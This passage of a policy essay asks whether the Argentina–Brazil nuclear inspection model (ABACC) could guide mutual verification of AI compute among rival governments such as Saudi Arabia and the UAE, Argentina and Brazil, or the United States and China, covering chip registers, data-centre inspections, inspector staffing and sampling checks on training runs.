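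Distillation and open weights make a finished model easier to spread than the means of making it, while the reverse is true of nuclear weapons. Brazil could buy centrifuge blueprints in Europe, but it still had to build the machines and feed them uranium. Somebody who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it. Two rival governments could promise not to publish weights above an agreed capability, and neither would need inspectors to notice a breach, because anyone could see the published weights. But nobody could get the weights back, and the promise would not bind developers in other countries. If a company in a third country published a model stronger than either rival was allowed to train, both could download it the same day without breaking their agreement.

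## Which AI rivals resemble Argentina and Brazil, and would they agree?

Most neighbouring countries could already download a stronger model than any they train themselves. A pair of AI rivals resembling Argentina and Brazil in 1990 would compete for influence without expecting to fight, have comparable amounts of compute, and control the data centres they would have to open to inspectors. At least one government would also need a reason to agree, either its own worries about the other's AI or foreigners' worries about its AI.

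| | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Argentina and Brazil | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Plans for more than 6 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres | Small | About 72 and 10 per cent of the world's new compute since 2022 |
| Who runs it | State-backed firms with American partners and customers | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| Source of chips | American, with US permission | Imported | American, and in China also domestic |
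| Rivalry | Fairly mild | Mild | Severe |
| Fear of the other's AI | No sign of it | No sign of it | Strong |

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

On paper, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) most resemble Argentina and Brazil. Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) describes a national AI company in each country. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the government of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, backs G42. In September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* put the UAE's target for data-centre capacity at 5 GW and Humain's at more than 6 GW. Together, that would power about 5.5 million Blackwell chips, assuming 20 MW for every 10,000 chips.

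So far the UAE and Saudi Arabia have much less. In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* that G42 would lead a group with American partners to build computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 Blackwell chips, were still due to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The United States has allowed Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of these chips, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

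Even 35,000 chips, working together at the speed assumed earlier, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 33 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that. Both countries have trained their own models, but they still turn to American companies for the strongest ones. Chips alone don't explain this, so the gap probably lies in engineers and methods, which inspectors can't count.

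Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia fully controls what happens in its data centres. Microsoft is the biggest customer of the UAE's G42, has invested $1.5 billion in it and has a seat on its board, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Saudi Arabia's Humain is also seeking outside capital, including through a stock-market listing (Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). When Humain added 84 megawatts with Nvidia in October 2026, 50 of them were for an unnamed American customer (The National (2026), *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*). Money also flows from the Gulf to American companies. OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands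 Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

Alfonsín could invite Sarney into Pilcaniyeu because the Argentine state owned the plant and everything in it. The Saudi government could not show Emirati engineers what an American customer's chips were computing unless the customer agreed.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for foreign investment and backed rival factions in Yemen's civil war, but neither shows any sign of fearing the other's AI. Iran is their more pressing worry. After Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target, the UAE began replacing it with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). This would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and an enemy might try to steal the list of locations.

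Harack and colleagues offer a speculative way round this problem. Both governments would inspect a shipping container full of chips and seal it. Its owner could then move it anywhere without telling the inspectors where it was, while instruments inside kept reporting on the chips' work. Harack and colleagues warn that a government might still locate the container by, for example, causing a small earthquake and timing when the instruments detected it.

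The need to reassure other countries gives Saudi Arabia and the UAE a better reason to cooperate than fear of each other does. When the United States approved chips for G42 and Humain, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for it to publish them. These requirements resemble the safeguards that Argentina and Brazil accepted on imported reactors, which the supplier set and which covered only what it had sold. A joint Saudi and Emirati inspectorate could help convince Washington that no chips were leaking to China, just as mutual inspection was meant to answer foreign doubts about Argentina and Brazil.

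But the Americans already get reports directly, and a neighbour's reports would add little unless the Americans agreed to relax their own checks in return. A limit on training would be even less useful to them. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs Gulf data centres to stay ahead of China in total compute, so a pact that kept those centres from running large jobs would defeat the purpose of sending the chips. The two governments might agree to keep a common register of chips if it helped them buy more, but they are much less likely to agree to inspect what the chips compute.

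### Argentina and Brazil again

Argentina and Brazil already have engineers who are used to inspecting each other's plants, rules for protecting industrial secrets and a joint secretariat in Rio. They would still need a new treaty to inspect each other's AI, since ABACC's covers only nuclear material, but they would know how to write one.

Argentina and Brazil have much less AI to inspect than the United States and China. About 18 per cent of the world's new compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than those two leaders, and Argentina and Brazil share it with Europe, the Gulf, Japan and everyone else. Darwish's *AI Policy in South America* (2024) describes both governments' strategies for building up AI at home and competing abroad. Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* found numerous bills before the region's legislatures but few settled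 rules, and called for governments to work together.

Countries with small programmes can still reach agreement. Brazil was testing only nine centrifuges in 1985, and governments may find it easier to accept limits before they have much to lose. But Collor and Menem could win credit abroad by opening nuclear plants that worried foreigners, and few people abroad worry about Argentine or Brazilian AI.

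Countries without leading AI models have more reason to fear losing access to someone else's. In June 2026 Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, to European organisations, and Europe then lost access to the model. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) uses the episode to argue for a multinational AI partnership. Argentina similarly resented Carter's suspension of uranium supplies in 1978, and that resentment helped bring about technical cooperation with Brazil, but not inspections.

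### The United States and China

The United States and China have the most to inspect, and each fears what the other might do with AI. Unlike Argentina and Brazil, they are not neighbours, and their rivalry is not mild. They are also unequal in compute, as the United States has acquired about seven times as much as China since 2022.

When one country is ahead, both have reasons to refuse an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China is behind and would gain from an agreement that slowed the leader. The country behind may instead fear that a limit would make its rival's lead permanent, as Brazil did in 1985. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. One of them draws the same warning from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal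 of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the two countries lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and checks compliance by tracking chips. It assumes that the parties don't trust each other, so it relies heavily on verification.

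In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. What they have agreed so far resembles the declaration that Sarney and Alfonsín signed in 1985, which also had no inspectors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on the 2024 agreement with an official dialogue about military uses of AI.

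### Who should inspect?

Researchers disagree about whether rival governments should inspect each other or leave inspections to a standing body. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about sixty arms-control professionals, researchers and students for two days to study its database of arms-control agreements. The database covers 1959 to 2015 and lists 99 provisions for checking compliance.

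The parties to a two-party agreement nearly always do the checking themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that they did so in 58 of 61 verification provisions. In agreements with more parties the share was 53 per cent, and standing bodies did the rest. Standing bodies ran only 21 per cent of all the provisions, but they ran 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which a party demands when it suspects a violation. The paper recommends that near-term agreements rely on governments overseeing AI companies bilaterally, while countries lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

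Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same database to argue for inspections by an international organisation from the start. A treaty with many members would need hundreds of mutual inspections, which would be hard to coordinate, and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They propose a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They also want unusual activity at a data centre to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

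The 95 per cent figure for two-party agreements is limited evidence because the 61 provisions are not independent decisions. A few American–Soviet treaties contain many provisions each. The database also includes only agreements that governments signed, so it can show how rivals inspect each other but not which rivals would agree to inspections.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, bears more directly on which rivals could agree. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 by how thoroughly they allow checking. The START I treaty of 1991 on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 59, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons scored 19. The paper attributes the strongest results to political symmetry, meaning both sides had equal reason and ability to demand inspection. The ranking depends partly on its weights, which favour the depth of access over the independence of inspectors.

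The American and Soviet case complicates the idea that a pair needs a mild rivalry. Americans and Soviets feared each other far more than Argentines and Brazilians did. Under a 1987 treaty, as Leklem and Maheshwari describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Equality may matter more than goodwill once two enemies want a deal. But those inspectors were counting missiles and did not need to know how the factory's other products worked, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge what a general-purpose chip had been used for.

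ABACC is missing from nearly all of this work. The three Uppsala studies and Hatz's review don't mention it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five arrangements, including the IAEA and the START treaties, but not ABACC. *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, by Schwab, another participant in the Uppsala project, excludes it because it covers only agreements signed by the United States, Russia or China. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to covering it, with the Quadripartite Agreement among its references.

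The gap matters because these authors mostly present a choice between mutual inspection and a standing body, which Argentina and Brazil did not have to make because ABACC combines the two. Harack and colleagues describe a similar mixture called peer certification, in which governments send groups of experts to examine one another's compliance. Their example is the international system against money laundering. They take no position on whether AI needs an international institution, but say one is most useful when three or more countries have complicated rules to administer together.

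ABACC's staffing also addresses a hiring problem that Leklem and Maheshwari raise. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could borrow engineers for about nine days a year each, as ABACC does. For an engineer who earns $1 million over 240 working days, nine days would cost about $38,000, so a pool the size of ABACC's would cost about $3.7 million a year. But these engineers would come from competing companies, so Argentina's old worry about industrial secrets would be more serious for AI.

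### Copying the steps of 1985–1991

Argentina and Brazil needed just over six years to get from a joint declaration to an agreement with the IAEA. Two AI rivals could follow the same steps:

| Step | Argentina and Brazil | Counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Tours of Pilcaniyeu, Aramar and Ezeiza, 1987–88 | Engineers tour each other's largest data centres | Foreign owners and customers must consent |
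| Standing committee | Meetings every 120 days from 1988 | Regular notice of new data centres, large training runs and accidents | Governments may not know what companies are planning |
| Common accounts | The Common System, 1990 | One register of chips and one format for logging their work | Nobody has run a trustworthy log at this scale |
| Joint agency | ABACC, 1991 | A small office that sends borrowed engineers across the border | Inspectors may work for a competitor |
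| Outside verifier | The IAEA, 1991 | An international AI agency, or the country that supplied the chips | No such agency exists |

The committee would be the easiest place to start, and its first task could be accident reporting. Argentina and Brazil promised to report nuclear accidents to each other years before either accepted inspectors. An AI version could require each government to warn the other when someone stole a model's weights or an AI agent broke into outside computers. This would need no access to data centres and would get officials used to calling each other.

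Common accounts would be much harder. For a Gulf pair, the register could start from the reports that G42 and Humain already have to give the United States. The log of work would have to begin with the state companies' own computing jobs, because their foreign customers would probably refuse to take part.

An outside verifier would be the hardest to find. Argentina and Brazil could call on the IAEA, which was already thirty-four years old in 1991. AI has no equivalent, and China and the United States disagree about who should create one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge, proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Sandia National Laboratories reports that American and Chinese policy statements differ on how large a role the UN should have. *Domestic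 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international AI agency could grow step by step, starting by developing safeguards and monitoring.

The six years would also be too long for AI rivals. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, six years would cut it by a factor of more than 46,000. Limits agreed at the first meeting would be useless by the time the outside verifier arrived. AI rivals would have to take several steps at once, such as building the register while the first visits were under way, which carries some risk, as the failed Korean talks showed.

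### Would a regional pact restrain anyone?

A regional pact in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE limited their own training runs would not require any change from developers in the United States and China, who build the strongest models. It would also cover only part of the computing on its own territory unless American customers in the Gulf accepted it. If the unnamed customer stayed out, the pact would cover at most 34 of the 84 megawatts that Humain added in October. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors under a regional agreement also have to allow for what non-members can do.

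This objection holds today, but it would weaken if the Gulf built anything close to the 11 GW it plans. American companies would then do much of their work there, and host governments could make inspection a condition of operating. The companies could, however, threaten to build elsewhere, and both governments want their business.

Supporters of a regional pact can reply that it would train inspectors and test methods for a larger agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that, according to some proposals, two-party treaties are more feasible in the shorter term. The best historical support comes from Baker, who found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspection covered research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear plants, and the Americans and Soviets inspected intermediate-range missiles before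 long-range ones. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI whose inspectors could quickly gain wider powers when governments were ready.

In those examples, however, the governments or agency already running a system extended it. A Gulf or South American inspectorate would have to persuade Washington and Beijing to adopt a system they had not helped to build. The two governments might adopt its methods without the institution, as other countries have done with ABACC.

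That may be enough to justify a trial, since AI inspection lacks tested methods more than anything else. Suppose a state company divided a year's work by 35,000 Blackwell chips into 10,000 equal stretches, and inspectors repeated some of them at random to look for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations. The run would occupy about 905 stretches, so 32 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A trusted data centre would need only about 110 chips to repeat those stretches, which would cost less than $5 million at $40,000 each. Harack and colleagues think that builders could plausibly start on a neutral data centre now, though they list security problems that have no publicly known solution.

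A trial would show how often repeated work failed to match the original for innocent reasons, how long inspectors took to resolve the mismatches, and whether companies would tolerate the interruption. It would show much less about cheating, because two countries that don't fear each other's AI have little motive to cheat. The governments could partly make up for this by paying some of their own engineers to hide a training run from the other country's inspectors.
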